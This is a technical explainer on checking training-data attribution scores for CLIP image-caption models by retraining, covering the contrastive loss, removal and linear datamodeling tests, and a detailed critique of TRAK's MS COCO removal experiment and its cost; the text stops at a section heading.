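# Testing training-data attribution for CLIP models by retraining

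## How CLIP is trained and what a retraining test measures

Training-data attribution traces a trained model's behaviour back to the examples in its training set. An attribution method gives each example a score that estimates how much the example raised or lowered some quantity, such as the model's confidence in one answer. Measuring this effect directly would take a full training run for each example, with that example left out, so many methods estimate it from the finished model instead. A *retraining test* checks these estimates. Researchers change the training set, train a new model on it, and compare the change in the model with the change that the scores predict.

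CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) models place images and text in a common space, so a program can measure how well a caption fits a picture. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first CLIP models, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. The largest model of one design took 18 days to train on 592 graphics processors. Repeating a run of that size a hundred times to check a set of attribution scores is impractical, so retraining tests for CLIP use smaller models and datasets, starting with MS COCO, a set of roughly 100,000 captioned photographs.

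### Two encoders and a matrix of similarities

A CLIP model consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, a vector that the model rescales to length 1. The dot product of an image embedding and a caption embedding is then their cosine similarity, which lies between −1 and 1 and is high when the two point in similar directions.

Training works on batches. The model takes N pairs, embeds all the images and all the captions, and computes the similarity $S_{ij}$ of every image i with every caption j. The N entries on the diagonal of this matrix belong to the real pairs. The other N² − N entries belong to combinations that do not match. For a given image, the captions of the other pairs in the batch are its *negatives*, and for a given caption the negatives are the other images. Training pushes the diagonal up and the rest down. In the form that *Bridging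 Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) gives, the loss (the quantity that training makes small) is

$$L = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[-\log\frac{e^{S_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{S_{ij}/\tau}}\;-\;\log\frac{e^{S_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{S_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

Each fraction is a softmax, which turns a row of numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. The left fraction is the probability of picking the correct caption for image i from the N captions in the batch, and the right fraction is the probability of picking the correct image for caption i. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of all 2N probabilities. It is called symmetric cross-entropy because it treats images and captions the same way.

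The temperature τ sets how sharply the softmax separates similar values. Radford and colleagues made it a learned parameter, started it at 0.07 and capped 1/τ at 100. A caption whose cosine similarity is 0.1 higher than another's is about four times as probable at the starting value and about 22,000 times as probable at the cap.

A batch of three pairs is small enough to work through. Suppose the encoders currently give these cosine similarities:

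| | Caption 1: a dog on a beach | Caption 2: a dog in the snow | Caption 3: a red bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Image 2 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Image 3 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

With τ = 0.1, every entry is multiplied by 10. For image 1, the entries become 3, 2 and 0, and their exponentials are 20.09, 7.39 and 1. The right caption has probability 20.09 / 28.47 = 0.705, so the loss term is −log 0.705 = 0.349. The same calculation gives 0.524 for image 2 and 0.124 for image 3. The loss terms for the columns, which match captions to images, are 0.505, 0.372 and 0.124. The six terms add up to 1.997, and the batch loss is their mean, 0.333.

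The two dogs account for most of the loss. In image 1's term, the snow caption has a probability of 0.26 and the bus caption 0.035, and the term pushes each wrong caption's score down with a strength equal to its probability. A negative that closely resembles the right answer (a "hard" negative) therefore contributes far more to what the model learns in a given step than an unrelated one.

The original training used batches of 32,768 pairs and ran for 32 epochs (full passes through the data).

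### Attribution scores and three tests of them

An attribution score refers to a particular *model output function*, a rule that turns the trained model and an input of interest into a single number. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, a paper that introduced a way of computing scores from gradients, define an attribution method as anything that takes an input of interest and a training set and returns one score per training example. For a pair i in training set S, the ideal that many methods approximate is the leave-one-out effect,

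$$f(\theta(S)) - f(\theta(S\setminus\{i\})),$$

where θ(S) stands for the model trained on S and f for the output function. A positive score marks a pair that raises the output and a negative score a pair that lowers it. To predict the effect of a group of pairs, most methods simply add up the scores of its members. Three retraining tests check such predictions.

A *removal test* deletes the k training pairs with the highest scores for one output, retrains the model, and measures how much that output drops. It can show that the top-ranked pairs jointly support the output, but not whether the pairs further down are in the right order or whether the negative scores are right. Deleting any few hundred pictures of dogs may well weaken the model's output for a caption about a dog, so the test should also compare the drop with the one caused by deleting the k pairs that look most like the target.

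The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS) is the rank correlation, across many random subsets of the training data, between the summed attribution scores of the pairs in each subset and the output of a model trained on that subset. It can test whether scores are right across the whole training set, including small and negative ones, but because it uses only ranks, it doesn't test whether the predicted changes have the right size. It is also a poor test of concentrated removals. If a caption depends on ten near-identical pairs, a random half of the data lacks all ten about once in a thousand draws, so the LDS rarely includes a model that has lost the association altogether.

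The two tests also differ in how much training they need as the number of targets grows. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues, 2023) uses both tests on diffusion models, a type of image generator. It notes that the models trained on random subsets can be reused for every target and every attribution method, whereas a removal test needs new models for each target. But the removal test directly measures the change that someone who wants to delete data would care about.

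A *selection test* trains a model on the highest-scoring examples and compares it with one trained on a control subset, such as a random one of the same size. It can show that the scores are useful for building a training set, but not that any single score is correct. The selected subset may win because the scores track something general, such as whether captions describe their images at all. Picking the top k also relies on adding up scores, and Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, stress that theory does not justify this for many popular methods. For example, two near-duplicates may each deserve a high score even though the second adds almost nothing to the first. Park and colleagues caution more generally that when scores are judged by how well they serve a further task, the result may depend too much on the particulars of that task.

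### Why "the model without this pair" is ambiguous

For an ordinary classifier, leaving an example out has a fairly definite meaning. Training minimises a sum with one term per example, and leaving an example out deletes only its term. An influence function estimates, from gradients, how the model would respond if one example counted slightly more or less. Deng and Tang (2024), in *A Versatile Influence Function for Data Attribution with Non-Decomposable Loss*, point out that the common derivation of influence functions requires a sum with one term per example. Contrastive losses do not decompose in this way, since each of their terms involves several examples.

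In CLIP's loss, each pair contributes two terms of its own, in which its image and caption are each other's correct match. It also appears as a negative in the denominators of the other pairs' terms. *Dissecting Representation Misalignment in Contrastive Learning via Influence Function* (2024) treats these as two separate influences. Removing a pair as a positive drops its own two terms but keeps its image and caption as negatives for other pairs. Removing it as a negative deletes its entries from the other pairs' terms but keeps its own two terms. The positive part can be separated from the rest of the loss, but the negative part depends on the embeddings of all the other pairs in the batch.

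In the three-pair batch, the negative role is about as large as the positive one. Deleting pair 2, the dog in the snow, removes its own two terms, which make up 0.895 of the total of 1.997. It also lowers the sum of the other four terms by 0.907, from 1.101 to 0.194, because pair 2 is no longer a negative for pairs 1 and 3.

A larger batch does not remove this effect, because each negative takes a smaller share of each softmax but appears in more of them. In the image-to-text half of the loss for a batch of N pairs, the probabilities assigned to wrong captions add up to N minus the sum of the correct-match probabilities. The average caption therefore receives, as a negative, a total probability of 1 minus the average correct-match probability, whatever N is. This total shrinks only as the model gets better at matching. With a batch of 32,768, a pair appears in the denominators of 65,534 loss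 terms that belong to other pairs each time it is used, and in about two million over 32 epochs.

A model retrained from scratch without a pair loses that pair both as a positive example and as a negative for other pairs. The CLIP formula that Park and colleagues use treats each pair's loss as two classification problems, with the rest of the batch as the wrong answers. It has no separate term for the pair's effect as a negative in other pairs' losses. A retraining test therefore measures a broader effect than the attribution score describes. If the two disagree, the approximation may be poor, or the score may be a fair estimate of the pair's effect as a positive alone.

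### Choices that fix the counterfactual

The *counterfactual* is the model that would have resulted from training on the other dataset. For CLIP, an experimenter has to make several choices before that model is uniquely defined.

One choice in a retraining test is which image-caption pairs to remove. The effect of a single pair is usually too small to distinguish from the variation between training runs, so experiments remove groups of pairs. Deciding what belongs in a group is partly a matter of judgement. For example, MS COCO gives each photograph several captions. Removing one of these pairs leaves the photograph in the training set with its other captions, so testing the photograph's influence requires removing all of them. Near-duplicates in web data raise the same difficulty, and experimenters have to find them first.

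The experimenter must also decide whether to fix the number of epochs or the number of samples seen, where every presentation of a pair counts as one sample. If the number of epochs is fixed, a smaller training set means fewer steps. If the number of samples seen is fixed, the remaining pairs are repeated more often. The difference is trivial if only a few hundred pairs out of 100,000 are deleted, but it matters when the data is halved. Training on half of 400 million pairs for 32 epochs gives 6.4 billion samples seen, against 12.8 billion for the full set, and matching the full figure would take 64 epochs. Fewer steps also compress the learning-rate schedule, which Radford and colleagues tied to the length of the run. In a selection test, a model trained on a small subset may therefore lose to one trained on everything simply because it trained for less time.

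Deleting a pair's row and column from the similarity matrix, as the influence calculation for negatives does, leaves a batch of N − 1, whereas an ordinary training program would draw another pair to keep the batch full. Suppose it replaces the snow dog with a bowl of soup, whose similarity is 0.30 with its own caption and 0 with everything else. Pair 1's average loss term, which was 0.427 with the snow dog present, becomes 0.095 with the soup and 0.049 if the gap is left open. Batch size is part of what the model optimises, and *Understanding Transferable Representation Learning and Zero-shot Transfer in CLIP* (2023) defines CLIP's loss for one fixed batch size. Keeping batches full is therefore the more natural counterfactual, but it measures the pair's effect relative to its replacement. A pair that is an average negative will then seem to have almost no effect in that role, and only unusually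 hard or easy negatives will stand out.

(These figures hold the encoders still. In a real run the change in one batch alters the weights, and through them the similarities in every later batch.)

The last of these choices is the training seed, which fixes the random parts of a run, such as the initial weights and the order of the batches. Using the same seed with and without the removed pairs gives both models the same initial weights. But shuffling a shorter list generally puts the pairs in a different order, so from early on the two runs use different batches, with different negatives. To avoid this, one would have to fix the order of the remaining pairs explicitly, and the result would still hold for only one of very many possible orders. The alternative is to average over seeds, which instead measures how the removal affects the *expected* output of training.

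If the seed alone gives an output a standard deviation of σ, and the experimenter trains r models on each of the two training sets, the difference between the two average outputs has a standard error of σ√(2/r). With σ = 0.03 in cosine similarity (an invented figure) and ten runs per training set, the standard error is 0.013, so a removal that shifts the similarity by 0.01 could not be reliably detected. Halving the standard error would take four times as many runs.

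### Which output to measure

The remaining choice is what to measure on the retrained model. The possible measurements differ in how they respond to small changes in the weights and in whether they depend on anything besides the pair or image in question.

| Output | Response to a small change in the model | Dependence on other candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of one pair | Smooth | None |
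| Logit of one pair against a candidate set | Smooth | All the captions and images in the set |
| Zero-shot margin of one image | Continuous, with a kink where the runner-up changes | The other class captions, mainly the closest |
| Zero-shot accuracy | Steps | The full list of class captions |
| Retrieval recall | Steps | Every item in the collection searched |

Cosine similarity is the simplest measure, and Park and colleagues use it in their removal test on MS COCO. However, a retrained model can show a lower similarity for the target and still match it just as well. CLIP's loss uses a softmax, whose output does not change when all its inputs shift by the same amount. Training therefore gives no direct reason for a matching pair to have a similarity of 0.30 rather than 0.25, as long as the similarities of the negatives fall equally. Also reporting the similarities of some unrelated pairs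 would reveal a general drift of this kind.

The logit against a candidate set removes that weakness. If p is the probability that the softmax gives to the right caption, the logit is log(p / (1 − p)), which works out as

$$-\log\sum_{j\neq i} e^{(S_{ij}-S_{ii})/\tau}.$$

Park and colleagues compute their scores for the sum of this logit and its counterpart from caption to image. The logit keeps changing when the probability is near 1 and barely moves, and it lets them reuse a formula for logistic regression, where attribution is well understood. However, its value depends on the candidate set as well as the pair. In the three-pair example, pair 1 has a summed logit of 1.29, which rises to 6.0 if the snow dog is removed from the candidates, even though the model is unchanged. An experimenter therefore has to use the same candidates for every retrained model, and a result found with random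 candidates may not hold with difficult ones. The logit also depends on the temperature, which each model learns separately, so it can differ between models even when every cosine similarity is the same.

Zero-shot classification applies the same matching to a task for which the model saw no labelled examples. The experimenter writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the model picks the caption most similar to the image. The *zero-shot margin* is the image's similarity to the correct caption minus its similarity to the closest wrong one. It is positive when the model is right, and its size measures how close the decision was. *Zero-shot accuracy* is the share of images with a positive margin. If an image's margin falls from 0.05 to 0.01, accuracy does not change, but a further fall to -0.01 makes the image count as wrong. ImageNet, a standard classification benchmark,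 has 50,000 validation images, so each image accounts for 0.002 percentage points. Accuracy over the full set therefore changes almost smoothly, but still only when decisions flip between right and wrong.

The measured output also depends on the wording of the class captions. Radford and colleagues raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points by writing "a photo of a" before the class name, and by another 3.5 by averaging over 80 such phrasings. Differences of that size would hide many effects of removing data, so all models in a test must use the same captions.

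*Retrieval recall* measures how often the correct caption is among the top K results when the model searches a collection with an image, or the correct image when it searches with a caption. Recall can change even when the cosine similarity of every matching pair stays the same. In the three-pair batch, if the similarity of image 2 with caption 1 rises from 0.25 to 0.31 and nothing else changes, image 2 retrieves caption 1 and caption 1 retrieves image 2. Both results are wrong, so recall at K = 1 falls from three out of three to two out of three in both directions. Recall also falls as the collection grows, because each added item could rank above the correct one, so recall on a collection of 1,000 images is not comparable with recall on 5,000.

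Accuracy and recall are step functions, which makes them poorly suited to some tests. For a single image, accuracy is 0 or 1, so an LDS computed on it would depend on ranking a hundred models that are nearly all tied. The gradient of a step function is also zero almost everywhere, so a gradient-based method cannot compute scores for accuracy or recall and has to use a smooth stand-in. In the selection work on language and vision-language models that Deng, Hu and colleagues survey, the usual stand-in is the loss on a validation set. When a selection test on CLIP then reports zero-shot accuracy, a poor result may mean that the scores predicted the loss badly, or that they predicted it well but the loss was a poor guide to accuracy.

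## Removing the pairs that TRAK ranks highest from MS COCO

Park and colleagues ran a removal test on CLIP models trained on MS COCO, with one image-caption pair at a time as the target. They scored the training pairs with TRAK (Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel), a method they derived for classifiers. Extending it to CLIP adds further approximations, which limit what the experiment can confirm.

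### How TRAK computes a score

TRAK treats the trained network as if it were a logistic regression, a much simpler model for which statisticians have had a good estimate of the leave-one-out effect since 1981. A logistic regression computes a logit f = θ·x + b from an example's features x and a fixed offset b. It converts the logit into a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ) of the right answer, and training chooses the θ that minimises the sum of log(1 + e⁻ᶠ) over all examples. At the minimum, the gradients of the examples cancel out. Example i contributes a gradient of size 1 − p in the direction of its features, so deleting it leaves the rest out of balance by that amount. One step of Newton's method, which divides the gradient by the curvature of the loss, approximately restores the balance. The estimated effect of example i on the logit of a target with features x is then

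$$a_i=\frac{x^\top H^{-1}x_i\,(1-p_i)}{1-p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i^\top H^{-1}x_i},\qquad H=\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)\,x_jx_j^\top .$$

The numerator is large when the example's features resemble the target's and the model does not yet fit the example well. The denominator corrects for the curvature lost by removing the example.

A neural network's output is not linear in its weights, so TRAK starts by linearising it around the trained weights θ*:

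$$f(z;\theta)\approx f(z;\theta^*)+\nabla f(z;\theta^*)^\top(\theta-\theta^*).$$

In this approximation, the gradient of each pair replaces its features x. Park and colleagues cite earlier work in which the approximation was fairly accurate for heavily overparameterised networks. It is still a strong assumption for a retraining test, because a model trained from scratch on different data can end up with weights far from θ*.

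Each gradient has one entry per weight, which makes the regression far too large to solve. TRAK therefore multiplies every gradient by the same random matrix to reduce it to k numbers (20,000 for CLIP). A theorem by Johnson and Lindenstrauss guarantees that this roughly preserves the dot products between gradients, which are all the regression uses. The matrix is too big to store (for a network with 300 million weights, it would take more than a terabyte even at k = 1,024), so the software generates its entries as needed. A larger k is not always better, since on CIFAR-2, a set of small cat and dog photographs, the LDS rose with k up to a point and then fell.

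With the projected gradients φ in place of the features, TRAK applies the Newton formula in a reduced form:

$$a_i=\phi(z)^\top\Big(\sum_j \phi_j\phi_j^\top\Big)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i).$$

This leaves out the denominator and the factors p(1 − p) in the curvature matrix. On CIFAR-2, the denominator made no difference to the LDS, and including the factors lowered it from 0.499 to 0.403. The inverse matrix is kept because the LDS fell to 0.056 without it.

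An invented example shows what the inverse matrix does. Suppose gradients have two components, a large one that all pairs share (typically about 10) and a small one that distinguishes them (typically about 1). The target's gradient is (10, 1), pair A's is also (10, 1), and pair B's is (12, −1). The dot products with the target are 101 for A and 119 for B, so B ranks higher even though its distinguishing component has the opposite sign from the target's. The inverse matrix divides each component's product by that component's typical squared size, which is 100 for the first and 1 for the second. Up to a common factor, A then scores 1 + 1 = 2 and B scores 1.2 − 1 = 0.2.

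To reduce the influence of the training seed, TRAK averages its estimates over several models, each trained on a random subset of the data. Park and colleagues used 100 models for CLIP. On CIFAR-2, a single model gave an LDS of 0.096 and 100 models gave about 0.5. They use subsets partly to deal with duplicates. If a photograph occurs twice, deleting one copy from the full set changes almost nothing, so both copies look unimportant. In a random half of the data, a copy that is present has an even chance of being the only one, in which case deleting it has a visible effect.

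The last step, a soft threshold, moves every score towards zero by a fixed amount and sets any score that would cross zero to zero. The rationale is that an output usually depends on few training examples, so the many small scores are mostly noise. Thresholding improved the LDS on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but not on the two binary tasks in the paper. It has little effect on a removal test because the surviving scores stay in the same order, so the 400 highest-ranked pairs change only if fewer than 400 scores remain positive.

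### The output function for CLIP

The output function that Park and colleagues define for CLIP is the sum of the logits for a pair's two classification problems, picking the right caption for the image and the right image for the caption. The softmax denominator cancels in each ratio p/(1 − p), so only the wrong matches remain in the sums:

$$f=-\log\sum_{j\neq i}e^{(S_{ij}-S_{ii})/\tau}-\log\sum_{j\neq i}e^{(S_{ji}-S_{ii})/\tau}.$$

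In both the preprint and the conference version, these sums run over all j from 1 to n, including the correct match, which must be a slip. The term for j = i equals 1, and adding it turns each logit into log p, so the expression becomes the negative of the pair's loss. For pair 1 in the three-pair batch described earlier, the two logits, 0.87 and 0.42, add up to 1.29, but the printed formula gives −0.85.

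The slip would change the ranking for anyone who implemented the printed version. A small change in p changes log p by only 1 − p times as much as it changes the logit. If the model already matches a pair with probability 0.99, the pair's gradient would therefore be a hundredth of what it should be. This factor differs from pair to pair, so it also changes the matrix in the middle of the formula. An appendix to the same paper warns against using the loss as the output function because it is too far from linear.

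(The printed formulas also lack the temperature τ. With plain cosine similarities and the batch size of 600 used on MS COCO, no pair could then have a matching probability above about 0.012, so S must stand for similarities already divided by τ.)

### Why the reduction to one regression is approximate

For a classifier with a single correct label, the reduction to logistic regression is exact up to the linearisation. If f is the logit of p, then the loss −log p equals log(1 + e⁻ᶠ), which is the loss of a logistic regression. CLIP's loss for a pair is instead

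$$\log(1+e^{-f_1})+\log(1+e^{-f_2}),$$

where f₁ and f₂ are the two logits. This is not a function of their sum. If both logits are 1, the loss is 0.63. If one is 3 and the other −1, their sum is still 2, but the loss is 1.36. A single logistic regression with a logit of 2 would have a loss of 0.13. The appendices to the conference version allow TRAK to be used with any loss that is a convex function of the output, but CLIP's loss does not meet this condition for the summed output because it depends on how the sum divides between the two logits.

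The mismatch affects the weight 1 − p that each training pair gets in the score. For pair 1 of the example, the weights for the two problems are 0.295 and 0.396. Applying the formula for a single regression to the summed logit of 1.29 gives 0.215, which is lower than either. The relative gap widens as the model learns a pair better. If both logits are 3, each separate weight is 0.047 and the combined one is 0.0025, about nineteen times smaller. Scores computed this way would shift towards pairs that the model still gets wrong.

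A closer approximation would treat every pair as two examples in the same regression, one for each direction, with separate gradients and weights. This would double the number of gradients to compute and store, and its effect on the ranking is hard to guess. The two weights are similar for a pair that is equally easy to match in both directions, but differ more for a pair whose generic caption fits dozens of photographs.

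TRAK's score also omits a pair's role as a negative, because the derivation assumes that deleting a pair removes only that pair's own loss. This omission probably matters on MS COCO. A batch of 600 drawn from about 100,000 pairs contains, on average, 2.4 of any given 400 pairs. If those 400 all resemble one target, they often appear together in a batch, where each is a hard negative for the others. Training then pushes each one's image away from the others' captions, which are similar to the target's. Deleting all 400 removes both their support for the target's match and this pressure against it. The retrained model reflects the net effect, while the scores estimate only the support.

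### The experiment

Park and colleagues trained CLIP models using OpenCLIP, an open-source implementation. The image encoder was a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and the text encoder was a Transformer. They trained for 100 epochs in batches of 600, using the Adam optimiser and a learning rate that started at 0.001. They augmented the images with random crops, horizontal flips and blurring.

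The targets were 100 randomly chosen image-caption pairs from the validation set. None were in the training data, so no method could succeed simply by ranking the target itself first. For each target, the test deleted the k highest-scoring training pairs, with k equal to 50 or 400, and averaged the result over ten models trained from scratch. The paper describes 400 as less than 0.5% of the training set, which implies more than 80,000 pairs. That fits a count of one pair per photograph, since counting each of a photograph's several captions separately would make 400 a much smaller share.

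The experiment compared TRAK with two other ways of choosing what to delete. One was similarity in CLIP's own embedding space, which averages the cosine similarity between the two images and that between the two captions. The other was TracIn, a method from 2020 that adds up dot products of loss gradients at checkpoints saved during training:

$$\sum_t \eta_t\,\nabla L(z;\theta_t)^\top\,\nabla L(z_i;\theta_t).$$

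Here η is the learning rate. One gradient step on pair i lowers the target's loss by roughly η times this dot product, so the sum estimates how much training on pair i lowered the target's loss over the whole run.

The average drop in similarity between the target image and its caption was as follows:

| Pairs removed | TRAK | Nearest neighbours in CLIP space | TracIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
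| 400 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

According to the appendix on training details, these drops are in cosine similarity divided by the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of image-caption similarities across the dataset, although the main text reads as if they were in raw cosine similarity. The drop of 0.36 is about a third of that range. If the similarities followed a normal distribution, it would be 1.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.4 for the nearest neighbours. If the range were 0.5 wide, for example, the raw drop would be 0.18.

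TRAK's advantage is large by any of these measures. Deleting its top 50 pairs lowered the similarity more than deleting the 400 nearest neighbours did. The drop averaged 0.0032 per pair for those 50 pairs and 0.0006 per pair for the next 350. A roughly correct ranking would be expected to produce this pattern, but it could also arise if the similarity had less far left to fall after the first 50 deletions.

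TracIn's drop at 400 pairs was not statistically significant. TracIn omits the inverse matrix that TRAK uses, which probably explains much of this. On CIFAR-2, TracIn had an LDS of 0.056, the same as TRAK without the matrix. Some of the pairs TracIn ranks highest on MS COCO look nearly arbitrary. For a photograph captioned as a large bathroom with a walk-in closet, its top five pairs included pictures of surfers and of an ornate street clock.

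The pairs that TRAK ranks highest suggest why it does better than nearest neighbours. One target shows giraffes, but its caption mentions only "a couple of animals" walking around the grass. Its nearest neighbours in CLIP space are photographs of giraffes with captions that name them. TRAK's top pairs have captions that repeat the phrase "a couple of animals", and the animals shown are not always giraffes. For a target showing a bathroom, TRAK picks two walk-in showers and a bedroom with a closet, while the nearest neighbours are all ordinary bathrooms. For a busy city street, the lists are much more alike, and one caption about a street filled with traffic appears in the lists from TRAK, nearest neighbours and TracIn.

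Such lists are easy to over-interpret. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) compares several attribution methods on diffusion models and finds that all of them rank skateboarding scenes highest for an MS COCO picture of a skateboarder. Even general-purpose image encoders, which have no information about the model being studied, produce plausible top-ranked examples. The evidence that TRAK's pairs matter to the CLIP model comes from the retraining.

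### How far the result supports the scores

The result is good evidence that TRAK can find a few hundred pairs that a particular match depends on, and that it does this better than similarity search. It is weaker evidence that TRAK's scores as a whole are accurate.

Park and colleagues count an association as learned when an image and its caption have a high similarity *relative to other image-caption pairs*, but their test measures only the target's similarity. That similarity could drop without the match becoming worse, because the similarities of wrong captions may fall equally. This could well happen for the giraffe photograph if the deleted pairs had taught the model something about animals in general. Dividing by the percentile range does not solve the problem, because it rescales similarities without comparing the target with anything. Park and colleagues report that other metrics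 gave similar results, which is reassuring, but they do not list those metrics. Ranking the correct caption among all validation captions would check directly whether the match had become worse, without further training.

The experiment did not include a control that deleted randomly chosen pairs. However, deleting 400 pairs chosen by TracIn had little effect, so the drop of 0.36 cannot be a general consequence of having 0.5% less data. A random control would still provide a baseline for the smaller figures, such as 0.06 for the 50 nearest neighbours. *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2023) includes a random control in a similar test, which deletes 1,000 training images, retrains an image generator and compares the pictures it produces before and after.

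A search for captions that share words with the target's would have been a more informative control for CLIP. The paper's TRAK examples often repeat phrases from the target caption, and CLIP's nearest neighbours may be a weak baseline if they favour overall subject matter over wording. The same paper makes this comparison for a language model that had learned facts from short texts. Deleting the texts that TRAK ranked highest lowered accuracy on the facts by 34%, clearly more than deleting the texts with the most word overlap. TRAK might also beat word overlap on CLIP, but captions are short and formulaic, so word overlap could be a better guide to influence there than it was for the language model.

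Similarity search still has some value as a predictor. *GUDA* (2026), which attributes generated images to groups of training images, finds that average CLIP similarity can compete with other methods at ranking the groups but is typically weaker at identifying the most influential one. The removal test on MS COCO depends entirely on the top of the ranking, where similarity seems to do worst, so the gap between 0.36 and 0.11 may overstate TRAK's advantage lower in the ranking.

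The experiment cannot settle that, because it leaves more than 99% of the ranking untested. It did not delete the lowest-scoring pairs to see whether the similarity would rise, although TRAK makes specific predictions about them. For the giraffes, TRAK ranks a photograph of "a couple of trunks" stacked on top of each other among the most harmful pairs. For another target, the nearest neighbour in CLIP space is a picture of a polar bear, but TRAK gives it a negative score, so the two methods predict opposite effects. Deleting groups of such pairs would be a sharper test than deleting the top 400, which both methods predict should help. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) examines both ends of the ranking for a small CIFAR-10 classifier, using lists computed from the true influence as the standard.

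The experiment also did not test whether the predicted effects were the right size. The scores only determined which pairs to delete, and the paper does not compare their sum with the measured drop. That comparison would not have been straightforward, because the scores refer to the summed logit and the test measured a similarity.

The LDS would cover the whole ranking, but the paper reports it for only four tasks: CIFAR-2, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a question-answering task with the language model BERT. TRAK's LDS on these tasks was good compared with those of rival methods but far from perfect. On ImageNet, it was 0.188 with 100 models, the number used for CLIP. An appendix cites the CLIP removals as a sign that TRAK "scores remain predictive" when nearly all the data is kept. The removals support this for the top few hundred pairs, but they provide little evidence about whether the scores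 would predict the effect of deleting 400 other pairs chosen for their source or content.

The pairs that TRAK ranks highest are influential, but they may not be the most influential. *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* found that a variant called D-TRAK did better at the same task with diffusion models. It measured the similarity between pictures generated before and after the top 1,000 images were removed, so a lower figure means a larger effect. The median similarity on three datasets was 0.881, 0.896 and 0.769 for D-TRAK, compared with 0.943, 0.942 and 0.840 for TRAK. Diffusion models are different enough from CLIP that D-TRAK may not outperform TRAK there, but the drop of 0.36 is still best read as a lower bound on how much a well-chosen set of 400 pairs could matter.

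### The number of training runs

The deleted pairs differ for every target and method, so each combination needs its own training sets and models. If the experiment followed its description literally, the count is as follows.

| Purpose | Training runs |
|---|---|
| Models from which TRAK computes its scores | 100 |
| Models trained on the full data, shared by all targets (assuming ten) | 10 |
| Removing 50 pairs: 100 targets × 3 methods × 10 runs | 3,000 |
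| Removing 400 pairs: 100 targets × 3 methods × 10 runs | 3,000 |

Checking the scores thus takes about sixty times as many runs as computing TRAK's scores. One run of 100 epochs on 80,000 to 100,000 examples processes 8 to 10 million samples, so 6,000 runs process 48 to 60 billion. That is several times the 12.8 billion samples processed in OpenAI's original CLIP training.

Some of this cost is avoidable. The paper reports only averages over the 100 targets, and ten runs per target are a poor way to make an average precise. With T targets and r runs for each, the variance of the average is

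$$\frac{1}{T}\left(s^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{r}\right),$$

where s is the standard deviation of the true effect across targets and σ is that of the seed noise in one run. (This ignores the noise in the models trained on the full data, which all conditions share.) If s and σ are equal, reducing the ten runs to one makes the standard error about 35% larger and saves 90% of the training. Spending the same 1,000 runs on 1,000 targets with one run each would cut the standard error by more than half. Repeated runs for the same target are worthwhile if the aim is to say which individual associations are fragile and which are not.

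Several targets can also share a reduced training set. In the language-model experiment, Park and colleagues took the 500 texts that TRAK ranked highest for each of 50 facts and deleted them all at once, a total of 17,914 texts, or about 1% of the data. The same approach would not work for all 100 targets on MS COCO, since it would remove up to 40,000 pairs. Removing the pairs for five unrelated targets at a time would delete about 2% of the data and cut the number of runs to a fifth, though the pairs removed for one target would have some effect on the results for the others.

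The missing random control, by contrast, would have required only twenty more training runs. A random set of deleted pairs does not depend on the target, so the same ten models for each of the two values of k could serve all 100 targets. Computing the scores can also take fewer training runs. On CIFAR-10, TRAK reached an LDS of 0.329 with 100 checkpoints from just five training runs, compared with 0.355 with 100 separate models.

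## Runs, seed noise and cost of a linear datamodeling score for CLIP

The removal test on MS COCO took about 6,000 training runs and examined only the top of each ranking. A linear datamodeling score (LDS) covers the whole ranking and usually takes 500 runs, each on half of the data. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published an LDS for a CLIP model, so its noise and cost have to be estimated from other models and from published figures for CLIP training.

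### The formula and the usual protocol

An LDS refers to a *query*, the literature's word for a target such as one image-caption pair from the validation set. The experimenter draws M random subsets of the training data, trains R models on each subset with different seeds, and computes

$$\mathrm{LDS}_q=\rho\left(\Big\{\sum_{i\in S_m}a_i\Big\}_{m=1}^{M},\;\Big\{\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}f_q(S_m,\xi_r)\Big\}_{m=1}^{M}\right).$$

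Here $a_i$ is the attribution score of training pair i for query q, $f_q(S_m,\xi_r)$ is the output for q of the model trained on subset $S_m$ with seed $\xi_r$, and ρ is the Spearman rank correlation. Papers report the linear datamodeling score averaged over many queries, often as many as 2,000. The score is called "linear" because Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) found that a linear function can predict a model's output from which examples its training subset contains.

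The usual protocol uses 100 random half-size subsets of the training data, with five seeds for each. Some experiments use many more seeds. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) used 100 subsets with 5, 10, 20 or 100 seeds each, and 100 seeds required 10,000 runs. The nearest precedent for CLIP is the work of Georgiev and colleagues, who applied the usual protocol to image generators trained on MS COCO, which has the same kind of photographs and captions as CLIP's training data.

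The same models work for every query and attribution method because the random subsets depend on neither. With CLIP, the experimenter could discard the models and keep only their embeddings of the validation set. At 1,024 two-byte numbers per embedding, 5,000 images and 25,000 captions take 61 megabytes per model, or 31 gigabytes for 500 models. Anyone could compute cosine similarities, logits against any candidate set and retrieval recall from these embeddings without further training.

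Such shared collections already exist for other models. *dattri* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024), a software library for data attribution, supplies trained models for six benchmark settings in image classification, text generation and music generation. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) provides the outputs of 12,000 image classifiers and 16,000 fine-tuned language models. Neither collection includes CLIP.

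For CLIP, the random draw should select whole photographs with all their captions. Halving the data also changes the negatives, because if the batch size stays at 600, any two remaining pairs appear in the same batch twice as often per epoch as they did in the full dataset.

### Why the LDS has not reached CLIP
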